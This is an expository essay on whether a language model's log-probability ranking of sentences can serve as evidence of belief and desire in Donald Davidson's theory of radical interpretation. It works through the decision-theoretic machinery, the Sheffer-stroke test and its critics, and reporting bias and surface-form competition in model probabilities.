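# Whether a language model's sentence ranking expresses a preference for truth or the likelihood of utterance

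## What does a language model rank, and what did Davidson want ranked?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a context, such as a question or the opening of an article, it can rank sentences by how likely they are to come next. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) wanted sentences ranked by how much a person would prefer them to be true. He held that an observer could, in principle, use this ranking alone to work out what the person believes and wants, and what their words mean. An observer can record either ranking without understanding the sentences, so it is worth asking whether the model's ranking could be used in place of Davidson's.

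A language model will very probably rank the proverb "Lightning never strikes twice" above "Lightning often strikes twice", where both are about strikes in the same place. The proverb is false, since lightning hits tall masts repeatedly. The second sentence is true of those masts, but people seldom write it. A meteorologist who ranks the sentences by how confident she is in each will put the proverb lower. A farmer who lost a barn to lightning last summer will put it higher, as the model does, but he does so because he would rather it were true, regardless of how often people quote it. The farmer's ranking and the model's differ once we add a third sentence, "Lightning will never kill anyone again". The farmer puts it first. The meteorologist gives it almost no credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1), and the model probably ranks it well below the proverb, because so few texts contain anything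 like it.

### From tokens to sentences

A model does not score a sentence in one go. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each point in a text it computes how probable every token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper on how researchers should read these numbers, set out the usual route from tokens to whole strings, the chain rule of probability. For a string of tokens w₁ to wₙ in a context c,

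p(w₁ … wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The product soon becomes very small, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The sum is the sentence's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the sentence is.

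Here is the sum for the two lightning sentences, with invented probabilities and on the simplifying assumption that each word is one token.

| | "Lightning never strikes twice" | "Lightning often strikes twice" |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Second word | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Third word | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fourth word | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00008 | 0.00000008 |
| Log-probability | −9.43 | −16.34 |

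In natural logarithms, the proverb's score is −6.91 − 1.61 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −9.43. (A full calculation would add a token for the full stop. Without it, the figure also covers every longer sentence that begins with these four words.) The proverb is a thousand times more likely than its rival. The second word contributes a factor of ten, the third a factor of two, and "twice" the remaining factor of fifty. That last factor is large because "Lightning never strikes" is a familiar phrase with a familiar ending, while "Lightning often strikes" could continue in many ways, such as "trees", "towers" or "the same ridge". The calculation has no term for whether lightning does strike twice. Facts about lightning can affect the result only through what people have written about it, and a later section discusses when that is enough to make the more likely sentence the true one.

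The ranking depends on the context c as well as on the sentences. After "A physicist who studies strikes on radio masts explained that", the probabilities shift and the order might well reverse. A model therefore has a separate ranking of sentences for each context, and "likelihood ranking" will always mean the order by log-probability in a stated context.

Researchers can obtain these rankings fairly easily. Some models output token probabilities as "logprobs". Wagner and Abend note that when a company withholds them, researchers can often approximate them by sampling many answers from the model and counting how often each comes up.

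### Base models and tuned models

A model's probabilities estimate different things depending on how developers trained it. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. A perfect base model would match the distribution of the text, giving each continuation exactly the probability that the process behind the text would produce it.

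Most models that people use are tuned, meaning they have had further training. Developers first continue the same training procedure, but only on instructions paired with responses that someone judged helpful, so the model learns a different distribution. Then they usually add training by reward, in which each response the model produces gets a score, often derived from human ratings. Because this reward depends on single responses and not on how probability is spread over them, on its own it would push the model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

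Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads six times in ten. A base model that continues the words "The coin landed on" will reflect how often writers put "heads" in that position, which may have little to do with this coin. A tuned model asked to guess the next toss, and rewarded for being right, does best by answering "heads" every time. It would then be right on 60 per cent of tosses, compared with 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it answered "heads" at random six times in ten. The ideal guesser therefore gives the word "heads" a probability of 1, although the chance of heads is 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the chance of an event should have the model state it in its answer rather than use the probabilities of the words.

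Their argument describes a model that fully optimises its training objective, which actual models don't do. Developers also penalise straying too far from the pretrained distribution, so a tuned model tends to keep some of the base model's behaviour. Still, the same log-probability can reflect a phrase's frequency in one model and its merit as an answer in another.

### An interpreter who starts from nothing

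Davidson's ordering is part of a thought experiment he called radical interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it as interpreting a speaker "from scratch", with no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes or what the speaker's utterances mean. In the later version, which is the relevant one here, the interpreter doesn't know the speaker's desires either, and has to work out all three from evidence that doesn't presuppose any of them.

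The difficulty is that what a speaker says depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. Davidson modelled his thought experiment on one by his teacher, W. V. O. Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" Perhaps the word means that there is a rabbit, and the speaker believes there is one. But it could equally mean that an ancestor's ghost is passing, if the speaker believes that ghosts take the shape of rabbits. An interpreter who knew either the belief or the meaning could work out the other, but at the start the interpreter knows neither.

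Davidson broke the circle with the principle of charity. As Ludwig (2011) formulates it in *Donald Davidson*, the principle holds that a speaker is largely rational and mostly right about his environment. The interpreter provisionally credits the speaker with true beliefs about what is in plain view and uses those beliefs to work out what his words mean. If a speaker says "Gavagai" as a rabbit passes, he presumably believes that a rabbit is passing, and "Gavagai" is presumably about rabbits. The interpreter can revise any single attribution if the whole picture makes better sense with the speaker mistaken on that point. But Davidson would not give up the general presumption, because he thought there would be no beliefs or meanings to find without it. He regarded being roughly consistent and roughly right about one's surroundings as part of having thoughts at all.

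In Davidson's earlier papers, the interpreter's evidence consisted of the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. From a 1978 lecture onwards he wanted richer evidence, for reasons Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. Yes-or-no data about what a speaker accepts may be enough to interpret "Gavagai", but more theoretical sentences get their meaning partly from what counts as evidence for them. If a sentence means that there is a patter on the roof, then accepting it should raise the speaker's confidence in the sentence that means that it is raining. To trace such links, an interpreter needs degrees of belief, which nobody can observe. Decision theory could derive them from preferences, but it assumed that the observer already knew what the preferences were about. Davidson therefore described them as preferences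 among sentences the interpreter does not yet understand. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) has the interpreter start from a record of which sentence in each of many pairs the speaker would rather have true. The next section explains how he gets from this record to beliefs, desires and meanings.

### Holding true, preferring true, asserting, being likely to say

Holding a sentence true is the attitude of believing it to be true, whether or not one ever utters it. Preferring one sentence true to another is a comparative attitude, that of wanting the first to be true rather than the second. Asserting a sentence is an act in which a speaker represents himself as holding it true, which, as Davidson insists, is not the same as holding it true. Utterance likelihood, which is neither an attitude nor an act, is the probability that a sentence is produced in a given context, regardless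 of whether it is true or what anyone thinks of it.

None of these implies any of the others. Suppose a patient waiting for test results has privately concluded that her illness has come back. She holds "The illness is back" true, would much rather have "The illness is gone" true, and will utter neither sentence to anyone. So holding a sentence true does not imply preferring it true, asserting it or being likely to utter it, and preferring it true does not imply any of the other three. A bribed, well-rehearsed witness who asserts "The car was red" was always going to say it, but he neither believes it nor cares what colour the car was. An actor playing the sentry at the start of *Hamlet* is almost certain to say that it is bitter cold, but he does not assert it. A colleague who announces halfway through a budget meeting that her grandfather kept bees asserts a sentence she was very unlikely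 to utter.

The grammatical form of a sentence does not settle whether a speaker is asserting it. Davidson points out that a speaker can use an imperative, "Look how fat this pig is", to assert that a pig is fat, and can use the indicative "It is foggy" to tease someone, tell a story or bore a neighbour. He knew of no convention that ties a form of sentence to one kind of act. So a model's giving high probability to an indicative sentence does not show that the model would be asserting the sentence if it produced it, let alone that the model believes it.

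Utterances have some value as evidence, since an interpreter of human beings has little besides behaviour to go on, and much of it is talk. Davidson accepts that honest assertion can reveal what a speaker holds true, but warns against relying on it heavily because he thinks sincere and literal assertion is not very common. He also says that the interpreter must be able to tell "often enough" what attitude a speaker has to the sentence spoken. Quine had been stricter about data, admitting only outward assent and dissent. A likelihood ranking looks closer to Quine's sort of evidence than to Davidson's, but it does not quite fit Quine's standard either, because in ordinary text nobody has asked the model whether it assents to the sentence.

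### Three questions

Ranking sentences by likelihood is by definition different from ranking them by truth, credence or preference. The definitions don't settle how often the likelihood ranking agrees with one of the others, or why.

Prompting or training might turn a language model's sentence ranking into evidence of attitudes. One can ask the model whether a sentence is true and look at the probability of "yes", or ask which of two sentences it would rather have true. The results are still probabilities of words, but the words now answer a question, and we often find out what people think from answers of this sort.

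Davidson did not specify how an interpreter should detect that an agent prefers one sentence true to another. He expected to find a workable test by trial, because with a wrong one "the theory will yield nothing intelligible". Someone could therefore propose a model's log-probabilities as the test and see what results. Davidson himself would probably have been doubtful. In a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's proposal to judge by typed conversation whether a machine thinks, he objected that such a test lets the judge observe too little of what lies outside the machine. He argued that to learn what the machine's words mean, an interpreter has to see what in a shared world causes them. A list of log-probabilities comes only with the text that preceded each sentence, so the interpreter has nothing to observe like the rabbit in the "Gavagai" example.

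## How does Davidson get belief, desire and meaning out of preferences about truth?

Davidson's interpreter has a record of which sentences an agent would rather have true, and notes on what was happening around her at the time. The interpreter first identifies the agent's words for "not", "and" and "or", then calculates how strongly she believes each sentence and how strongly she wants it to be true, and finally works out what the sentences mean. Davidson wanted to show that this evidence could be enough in principle, and how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. He did not suppose that anyone learns a language this way.

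### Why holding true was not enough

Davidson made the change partly because, as already mentioned, an interpreter needs degrees of belief to see what the agent counts as evidence for what. *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* gives another reason. Holding a sentence true has no direct connection with action, so an interpreter can't tell that someone does so without assuming a good deal about what that person wants. When a dinner guest praises the soup, for example, we conclude that he thinks it good only if we assume he would rather be honest than polite. Since the interpreter has to make assumptions about desire anyway, Davidson preferred to start from an attitude that already involves desire.

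Davidson already hoped for a theory that would rest on preferences between sentences in a 1974 paper, which Flaten quotes in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation* (2020). He first tried to build one in the 1978 lecture, taking most of the machinery from decision theory.

### Ramsey's gambles

The British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had faced a smaller version of the problem in the 1920s. People's choices depend on how much they value the possible outcomes and how likely they think each one is, but an observer sees only the choices. In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may not offer the view, while the other is harder but certainly does. Suppose the climber values the hard climb exactly halfway between the easy climb with the view and the easy climb without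 it. He will then choose the easy mountain if he thinks it more likely than not to offer the view, so his choice indicates how likely he thinks the view is.

The observer in this example already knows how the climber values the outcomes. Ramsey showed how to do without that knowledge. The first step is to find an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not, perhaps a coin landing heads. Suppose she prefers a horse to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. The observer offers her two bets, one that gives her the horse on heads and nothing on tails, and another that gives her the horse on tails and nothing on heads. If she is indifferent between them, she considers heads and tails equally likely, because she wants the horse.

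Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980) explain how the observer continues from there in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala*, a Swedish report on a series of Davidson's lectures. The observer offers her either the bicycle for certain or the toss for the horse. If she is indifferent, the bicycle lies halfway in value between the horse and nothing, at 0.5 if we put the horse at 1 and nothing at 0. More choices of this kind fill in the scale. To find her credence in rain tomorrow, the observer offers her the horse if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If she values this offer as much as a prize at 0.3 on the scale, her credence in rain is 0.3. The method assumes that she values a gamble at the sum of its prizes' values, each multiplied by the prize's probability.

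Ramsey gave content to the idea of degrees of belief by finding a pattern in preferences, which show up in behaviour. In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, Davidson (1996) calls this "a brilliant strategy" and takes it as a model for his own. He hoped that a more complex pattern would give content to the ideas of truth and meaning.

Davidson could not adopt the gambles as they stood, because an observer has to describe a gamble in order to offer it. "You get the horse if the coin lands heads" links two events, presumably as cause and effect, and an observer can't know that the agent has grasped the link without already understanding much of her language. The wording matters even when they share a language. Flaten cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200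 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. People seem to rank partly the description, and an experimenter who assumes that they understand it as he does may be wrong.

### Probabilities without gambles

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory in 1965 that makes no direct use of gambles. In his theory the agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome their truth. Davidson kept the structure but replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences. Let prob(s) be the agent's credence in the sentence s, and des(s) its desirability. Jeffrey's central assumption, the desirability axiom, concerns sentences that exclude each other. If prob(s and t) = 0 and prob(s or t) is not 0, then

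des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t), where w = prob(s) / [prob(s) + prob(t)].

The desirability of "s or t" is thus an average of the desirabilities of s and t, weighted by their probabilities.

Davidson uses averages of this sort where Ramsey used gambles, because anyone who wants a sentence to be true takes a chance on what else will be true along with it. His example is the sentence "The agent bets one dollar", where the agent expects to win five dollars if the next card is a club. The sentence can come true with a club or without one. If she puts the chance of a club at a quarter, and winning has a desirability of 4 and losing −1, the desirability of the sentence is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25.

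Jeffrey gives every tautology a desirability of 0. A tautology is a sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "It will snow tomorrow or it won't", and nobody is pleased or sorry to learn that it is true. Any sentence the agent is nearly sure is true has a desirability close to 0. Davidson remarks that he would get little satisfaction from learning that no meteor would strike him before he finished his paragraph, although he would mind very much if one did. Desirability in this sense is how much the agent would pay to make certain that a sentence is true, which may be very little even in a matter of life and death.

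Now let t be the negation of s. The two sentences exclude each other, their probabilities add up to 1, and "s or not-s" is a tautology, so the axiom becomes

0 = prob(s) × des(s) + (1 − prob(s)) × des(not-s).

Solving for prob(s) gives

prob(s) = −des(not-s) / [des(s) − des(not-s)] = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s)).

Suppose des(s) = 3 and des(not-s) = −1. Then prob(s) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Take another sentence t that is just as desirable, with des(t) = 3, but whose negation is much worse, with des(not-t) = −9. Then prob(t) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Whether t is true matters more to the agent than whether s is true, since the difference in desirability between truth and falsity is 12 for t and only 4 for s. Yet she would welcome the truth of t no more than the truth of s, because she already expects t to be true.

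In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson illustrates this with two sentences about the next day, one about no nuclear war breaking out and the other about his finding a quarter in the street. He says that he may desire the truth of the two equally, though he would mind a war enormously more than not finding a coin. The two desires can be equal because he is almost certain that there will be no war and almost certain that he won't find a coin. If we give both sentences a desirability of 1, a desirability of −99,999 for war gives peace a probability of 0.99999, and a desirability of −0.001 for finding no coin gives finding one a probability of about 0.001.

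The interpreter starts with only the order of the sentences, not these numbers, but the order is enough for some comparisons of probability. If two sentences tie above a tautology, and the agent would rather have the first one's negation true than the second one's, then she thinks the first sentence less probable. Given further assumptions about how rich her ranking is, such comparisons yield a numerical scale. The equation doesn't determine the probability of a sentence s to which the agent is indifferent, because when s and not-s both have desirability 0, any value of prob(s) satisfies it. The interpreter can then combine s with a sentence g that the agent does care about, and add prob(s and g) to prob(s and not-g).

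Even a complete ranking does not uniquely determine the probabilities and desirabilities. In a simple case of Rabinowicz's general rule, we can choose a small number c, multiply each sentence's probability by 1 + c × des, where des is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. If the factor is positive for every sentence, the new numbers satisfy the axiom and preserve the preference ranking. The example below uses two invented sentences and c = 0.1.

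| | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Y | 0.38 | 3 | 0.49 | 2.31 |

The agent prefers Y to X on both sets of numbers. She thinks X is more likely than Y on the original numbers, and the new ones reverse that order. Her preferences give no basis for choosing between the two sets.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, regard this as a serious defect, because there is normally a fact about which of two things a person thinks more likely. They note that the freedom disappears if there is no limit to how desirable things can be for the agent, but they doubt that people's desires are like that. Their objection is sound, but they go too far in extending it to nearly all pairs of sentences that are neither close to neutral nor close to impossible. If two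 sentences are equally desirable, both probabilities change by the same factor, so their order stays the same. This may apply to their example, in which an agent compares having a successful career and snow in London with having a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two are equally desirable, and her preferences determine which she thinks more likely.

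Davidson thought it appropriate for decision theory to leave some room for different descriptions of the same agent, as he thought interpretation does, and he compared the room in interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison understates how much the descriptions can differ, because changing units never changes which of two parcels is heavier.

### Finding the word for "not both"

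To use the probability formula, the interpreter must recognise negations and tautologies, and so far can recognise neither. Davidson starts with the Sheffer stroke, the connective "not both", written "|". The compound s|t is false if s and t are both true, and true otherwise. Logicians can define all the other truth-functional connectives from it. "Not s" is s|s, "s and t" is (s|t)|(s|t), and "s or t" is (s|s)|(t|t). The compound t|(t|t) means that t and not-t are not both true, so it is a tautology.

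Preferences can reveal the stroke because of a rule that follows from the equation above. If prob(s) × des(s) and prob(not-s) × des(not-s) add up to 0, the two desirabilities can't both be positive or both be negative. A sentence and its negation therefore can't both rank above a tautology, nor can they both rank below one. (A later section applies this rule to log-probabilities.)

Suppose the agent's language has a word, "ko", that joins two sentences into a longer one. The interpreter can test whether "ko" means "not both" as follows.

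1. Take any sentence t and form "t ko (t ko t)". If "ko" means "not both", this is a tautology and marks the neutral point in the ranking.
2. Take any sentence s and compare both s and "s ko s" with the neutral point. If s ranks above it, "s ko s" must not rank above it. If s ranks below it, "s ko s" must not rank below it. This has to hold for every choice of s and t.
3. Check that the agent does not rank all sentences of the form "s ko s" equally.

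For instance, if s means that the well is dry, s will probably rank below the neutral point, and "s ko s" should rank at or above it, as "The well is not dry" would. (The short formula for the tautology is Rabinowicz's simplification of Davidson's longer one.) Davidson maintains that if "ko" passes the test and is truth-functional, meaning that the truth of the compound depends only on the truth of its parts, it can only mean "not both".

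Rabinowicz found that this is not quite right. The table shows how several candidates fare.

| What "ko" means | s ko s | t ko (t ko t) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not both | not s | a tautology | Passes |
| and | s | t | Fails step 2 if the agent prefers any sentence to another |
| if … then | a tautology | a tautology | Passes step 2, fails step 3 |
| neither … nor | not s | a contradiction | Passes |
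| a connective that makes every compound false | a contradiction | a contradiction | Passes |

The last two candidates pass step 2 only because it has nothing to check. In Jeffrey's theory a contradiction has no desirability and no place in the ranking, so no sentence ranks above or below the supposed neutral point. Rabinowicz's remedy is to require that some sentence rank at least as high as "t ko (t ko t)". Davidson could have added this condition without giving up anything.

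### The attempts before the stroke

The stroke was at least the third connective Davidson tried. According to Rabinowicz, he began with "neither … nor" in his 1978 lecture in Kirchberg, Austria, published in 1980. To identify that connective, he relied on the principle that an agent prefers s to t exactly when she prefers not-t to not-s. The principle can fail because it ignores probability. Suppose that s and not-s have desirabilities of 3 and −1, and t and not-t have desirabilities of 2 and −6. The agent then prefers s to t but also prefers not-s to not-t, which contradicts the principle.

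Davidson knew that the principle did not hold generally. He thought it held for sentences that are probabilistically independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other, and he hoped to identify such pairs from preferences. The philosopher Isaac Levi showed that they can't be identified this way. If two sentences are independent on one set of probabilities that fits the agent's ranking, infinitely many other sets fit it equally well but make the sentences dependent. Levi suggested that the interpreter might narrow the choice by charity, using his own beliefs as a guide. Rabinowicz replies that charity has no role until the interpreter has worked out how probable the agent thinks the sentences are, though he allows that the interpreter might go back and revise if difficulties arise later.

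Restricting the principle to independent sentences would not have saved it. The numbers in the example above can come from independent sentences if s has a probability of 0.25 and t one of 0.75, and if the truth of s adds 4 to the value of any situation and the truth of t adds 8. The principle requires s and t to be equally probable. Even a correct version could not have distinguished "neither … nor" from "not both", because joining a sentence to itself with either connective gives its negation.

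In a lecture in Oslo in the autumn of 1979, Davidson tried exclusive disjunction, "either s or t but not both". He assumed that its desirability always lies between those of s and t, or equals one of them. Stig Kanger, a Swedish logician in the audience, showed him that it doesn't. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, C, D and E, exactly one of which will happen. Their values are 0, 2 and 3, on a scale that puts the worst outcome at 0 rather than a tautology. "C or D" has a value of 1, and "C or E" has a value of 1.5. If exactly one of these two compounds is true, the outcome must be D or E, so their exclusive disjunction has a value of 2.5, which is higher than both. The assumption is guaranteed to hold only for sentences that can't both be true, and here both compounds are true if C happens.

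Accounts conflict about when Davidson arrived at the stroke. Rabinowicz writes that Davidson presented it in his lectures at Uppsala in the spring of 1980, where Kanger was his host. But Rabinowicz and Österberg, reporting on those lectures the same year, wrote that Davidson had pointed out the problem of identifying the connectives but had not yet found a method for doing so. The report was written closer to the event, but Davidson himself helped Rabinowicz with the history for the later account.

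The printed versions can also mislead. *Expressing Evaluations*, which appeared in 1984, gives the stroke test without step 3 and instead requires that "s ko t" and "t ko s" always tie. This excludes "if … then", but it allows a connective that makes every compound true. Rabinowicz dates the addition of step 3 to a paper of 1990. *Problems of Rationality* (2004) dates *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* to 1980, yet the essay printed there includes step 3. It also cites books published in 1983 and 1984, and in it Davidson thanks Kanger for showing why an earlier attempt failed. The 2004 text is therefore a revision, and anyone who wants to know what Davidson proposed in 1980 has to read the original, which had a slightly different title.

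### From connectives to meanings

Once the interpreter has identified the stroke, they can use it to find the other connectives. If putting "na" in front of a sentence s always gives a sentence that ties with s|s, then "na" means "not". The interpreter finds "and" and "or" in the same way, from their definitions. Knowing "not" and a tautology, the interpreter can use the probability formula to work out how strongly the agent believes and desires every sentence. The interpreter might then know that she gives one sentence a credence of 0.9 and would hate another to be true, without knowing what either is about.

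Next the interpreter looks for logical structure in the sentences that the speaker believes. If the speaker accepts "Fb" whenever she accepts sentences of the forms "a = b" and "Fa", the symbol between a and b is probably her sign for identity. The interpreter uses similar patterns to identify her words for "all" and "some" and to tell names from predicates.

The interpreter does not need the notes on what was happening around the agent until this stage. Davidson imagines an interpreter who notices that the agent gives a certain sentence high credence when the coffee is ready and low credence when it isn't, and who tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Conclusions of this form make up what Davidson calls a theory of truth for the agent's language, an idea he adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski. In such a theory, the conditions under which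 a sentence is true follow from what its words contribute, so a limited number of words can account for an unlimited number of sentences.

Degrees of belief give the interpreter finer evidence than a plain yes or no. A downpour in the open should raise the agent's credence in "It is raining" close to 1, and rain she can barely see should raise it less. If her credence in a sentence does not vary in this way, the interpreter has a reason to doubt that the sentence is about rain. For sentences about things nobody can see, the interpreter relies mainly on conditional probabilities, meaning how probable the agent thinks one sentence is if another is true. These show which sentences she connects, such as one about patter on the roof and one about rain.

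The principle of charity enters at this last stage, because the interpreter can give the coffee sentence a meaning only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about whether the coffee is ready. As a rough guide, Davidson gives agreement about what is openly visible more weight than agreement about what is hidden, and usually gives agreement about general laws more weight than agreement about single cases. He concedes that his account of these norms is crude in places. The interpreter has assumed from the beginning, however, that the speaker is largely consistent, since he could not have used the desirability axiom otherwise.

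### Doubts about the procedure

The test assumes that "ko" is truth-functional, and Rabinowicz asks how the interpreter could know this. The word might mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both", and some such connectives could pass the test. The interpreter could easily settle the matter if she also knew which sentences the agent holds true and which he holds false. She could check, for example, that he holds "s ko t" false exactly when he holds both s and t true. Davidson chose not to use such evidence in his later work. Rabinowicz suspects that Davidson either found it more elegant to use one kind of evidence or had come to doubt whether holding true fits well with degrees of belief. Someone who holds each of two sentences true should also hold their conjunction true, but sentences can be highly probable individually without their conjunction being so. For example,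 a person can be nearly sure of each ticket in a lottery that it will lose, and still be certain that one of them will win.

Another objection is that the procedure looks circular. The test works only if the agent's preferences have the structure that Jeffrey's theory requires, and the interpreter can't check that they do without knowing which words mean "not" and "or". The agent might instead rank sentences by the best thing that could happen if they were true. Her word for "not both" would still pass the test, because no sentence would rank above a tautology, and if a sentence ranked below one, its negation would be compatible with the best outcome and so would tie with the tautology. But the probabilities would be nonsense, because the formula would give a probability of 0 to every sentence that excludes the best outcome.

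Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer both objections by saying that the interpreter can try an assumption and see whether it works. The interpreter assumes that "ko" means "not both" and checks whether the rest of the agent's ranking makes sense. If it doesn't, the interpreter tries another word, or eventually looks for other evidence. This is a good reply, because wrong guesses would show up in the ranking. If "ko" means "not both", joining "s ko s" to itself with "ko" gives a sentence equivalent to s, so the two should tie. If "ko" means "it is impossible that both", the longer sentence means only that s is possible, and a farmer who hopes for rain would prefer rain to the mere possibility of it. The interpreter could also detect an agent who ranks sentences by their best outcomes, because she would always rank "s or t" equal to the better of the two. Under the desirability axiom, "s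 or t" falls strictly between them if they exclude each other, differ in desirability and both have some probability.

Trial and error helps less with Rabinowicz's most serious objection, which concerns the size of the agent's language. Davidson gets from a ranking to numbers by using a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory. The theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist only if the ranked items meet two conditions. First, for every consistent item there must be a stronger consistent one, as "It will rain and the wind will drop" is stronger than "It will rain". Second, for every set of items, even an infinite one, there must be a single item exactly as strong as the whole set.

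No language can meet both demands. If it has finitely many simple sentences, a long conjunction can settle whether each one is true, and no consistent sentence is stronger than that conjunction, which breaks the first demand. If it has infinitely many, there is a set that contains, for each simple sentence, either that sentence or its negation. A single sentence as strong as this set would also settle whether each simple sentence is true, so no consistent sentence could be stronger, and the first demand would fail again. Jeffrey's propositions avoid the problem because there can be more of them than any language has sentences.

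Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project, as it stands, is "doomed from the start", and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson endorse the objection. But Rabinowicz notes that the proof uses the two demands only to show that suitable numbers exist, not to show how far the ranking fixes them. Davidson therefore loses the guarantee that such numbers exist. An interpreter might still find numbers that fit a particular agent's ranking, and would then know how much they could vary and still fit it. Rabinowicz allows that an approximate version of the theorem, for rich enough languages, might rescue the project. He adds that proving one would not be trivial, and that Davidson never took up the problem.

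## When is the likelier sentence also the true one?

A language model's log-probabilities can agree with the facts only as far as people's writing does. They often agree on simple matters, since far more texts name Paris as the capital of France than name Lyon. But to state a fact, a writer has to believe it, think it worth mentioning and choose words for it. Each of these steps can change which of two sentences is more likely.

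### From a fact to a sentence

Suppose A and B are sentences that give rival answers to the same question, and that writers state only what they believe. For a base model that has matched its training text perfectly,

p(A) / p(B) = [b(A) / b(B)] × [m(A) / m(B)] × [w(A) / w(B)].

Here b(A) is how often a writer concerned with the question believes the answer that A gives, m(A) is how often a writer with that belief states it, and w(A) is the share of those statements that use A's exact words. Truth affects only b, and only if writers tend to be right. Newsworthiness affects m. Length, word frequency and style affect w, because every extra token lowers the sentence's probability, and a rare word usually lowers it more than a common one. "The shop is shut" is therefore more likely than "The emporium is shut until further notice", even when both are true of the same shop.

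If the sentences answer different questions, their likelihoods also depend on how often each question comes up. "The train was late" is much more likely than "Tellurium has 52 protons" because people write about trains far more than about tellurium. It is more likely even though it is true only of some trains, while the sentence about tellurium is always true.

Wagner and Abend work out when the probability of the words equals the probability of the event. In their case of an observed outcome, a writer sees how a coin has landed and always reports it, in the same words. The share of reports with "heads" in them is then the share of tosses that landed heads. For this to hold, writers must be right about what happened, report it without selection and report it faithfully. Each outcome must also have only one wording, or else we have to add up the probabilities of all its wordings. (A writer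 who has to guess an outcome is a different case, which a later section takes up.)

Even under these conditions, the more likely sentence can be false on a given occasion. If the coin lands heads six times in ten, "The coin landed on heads" is the more likely report of any toss, including the four in ten that land tails. The more likely sentence is certain to be true only if the answer never varies, as with the capital of France.

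A ranking can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. If writers believe A nine times as often as B, A still ranks above B unless the other two ratios together favour B by more than nine to one.

### The yellow banana

Such large ratios do occur. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, who found that language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow when readers will assume it. Researchers call this mismatch between what happens and what people report "reporting bias".

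Writers' tendency to mention unusual colours more often than usual ones could reverse a ranking. In an invented example, writers see 1,000 bananas, 950 yellow and 50 green. They mention the colour of 2 per cent of the yellow bananas and half of the green ones, so they describe 19 bananas as yellow and 25 as green. Yellow bananas are 19 times as common, but writers are 25 times as likely to mention a green banana's colour. A model that matched these texts perfectly would give "green" a probability of 57 per cent wherever a writer was about to name a banana's colour.

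Nobody in this example is mistaken or dishonest, and more text of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. A different kind of text might help. Someone writing a picture book to teach children their colours has a reason to state the obvious, so "yellow" should rank first by a wide margin in that context.

### What most writers believe

When writers are mistaken, a model that matches their text will reproduce the mistake. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that is asked whether the Earth is flat or round and gives each answer in proportion to how many people believe it. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, it would answer "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent and "not sure" 10 per cent. They object that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10 per cent probability just because one person in ten believes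 in it.

The order, at least, is right in this example. But a collection of texts, unlike a survey, gives more weight to people who state their view more often. Someone who thinks the Earth is round rarely has reason to write it down, while someone who thinks it is flat may do so often. If believers in a flat Earth stated their view more than eight times as often per person as believers in a round Earth, "The Earth is flat" would become the more likely sentence, even though they would still be a small minority.

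The proverb "Lightning never strikes twice" is also likely because many people write it to console someone after bad luck, without having any view about lightning. Their reports are not faithful in Wagner and Abend's sense, so the sentence's frequency is weak evidence even of what people believe.

### One fact, many wordings

Wagner and Abend also consider outcomes that writers can describe in more than one way. When "The coin landed on heads" and "Heads" report the same toss, they are true or false together, so a ranking by truth would tie them. A model will nearly always rank one above the other, depending on which wording is more usual in the context.

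The effect matters more when it changes the order of a right answer and a wrong one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described and named the problem. A surface form is a particular string of words, and all the strings that express the same answer share its probability. One example in the paper asks which nation in North America has the most people. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. The right answer was still as probable as before, but most of its probability belonged to wordings that were no longer among the options.

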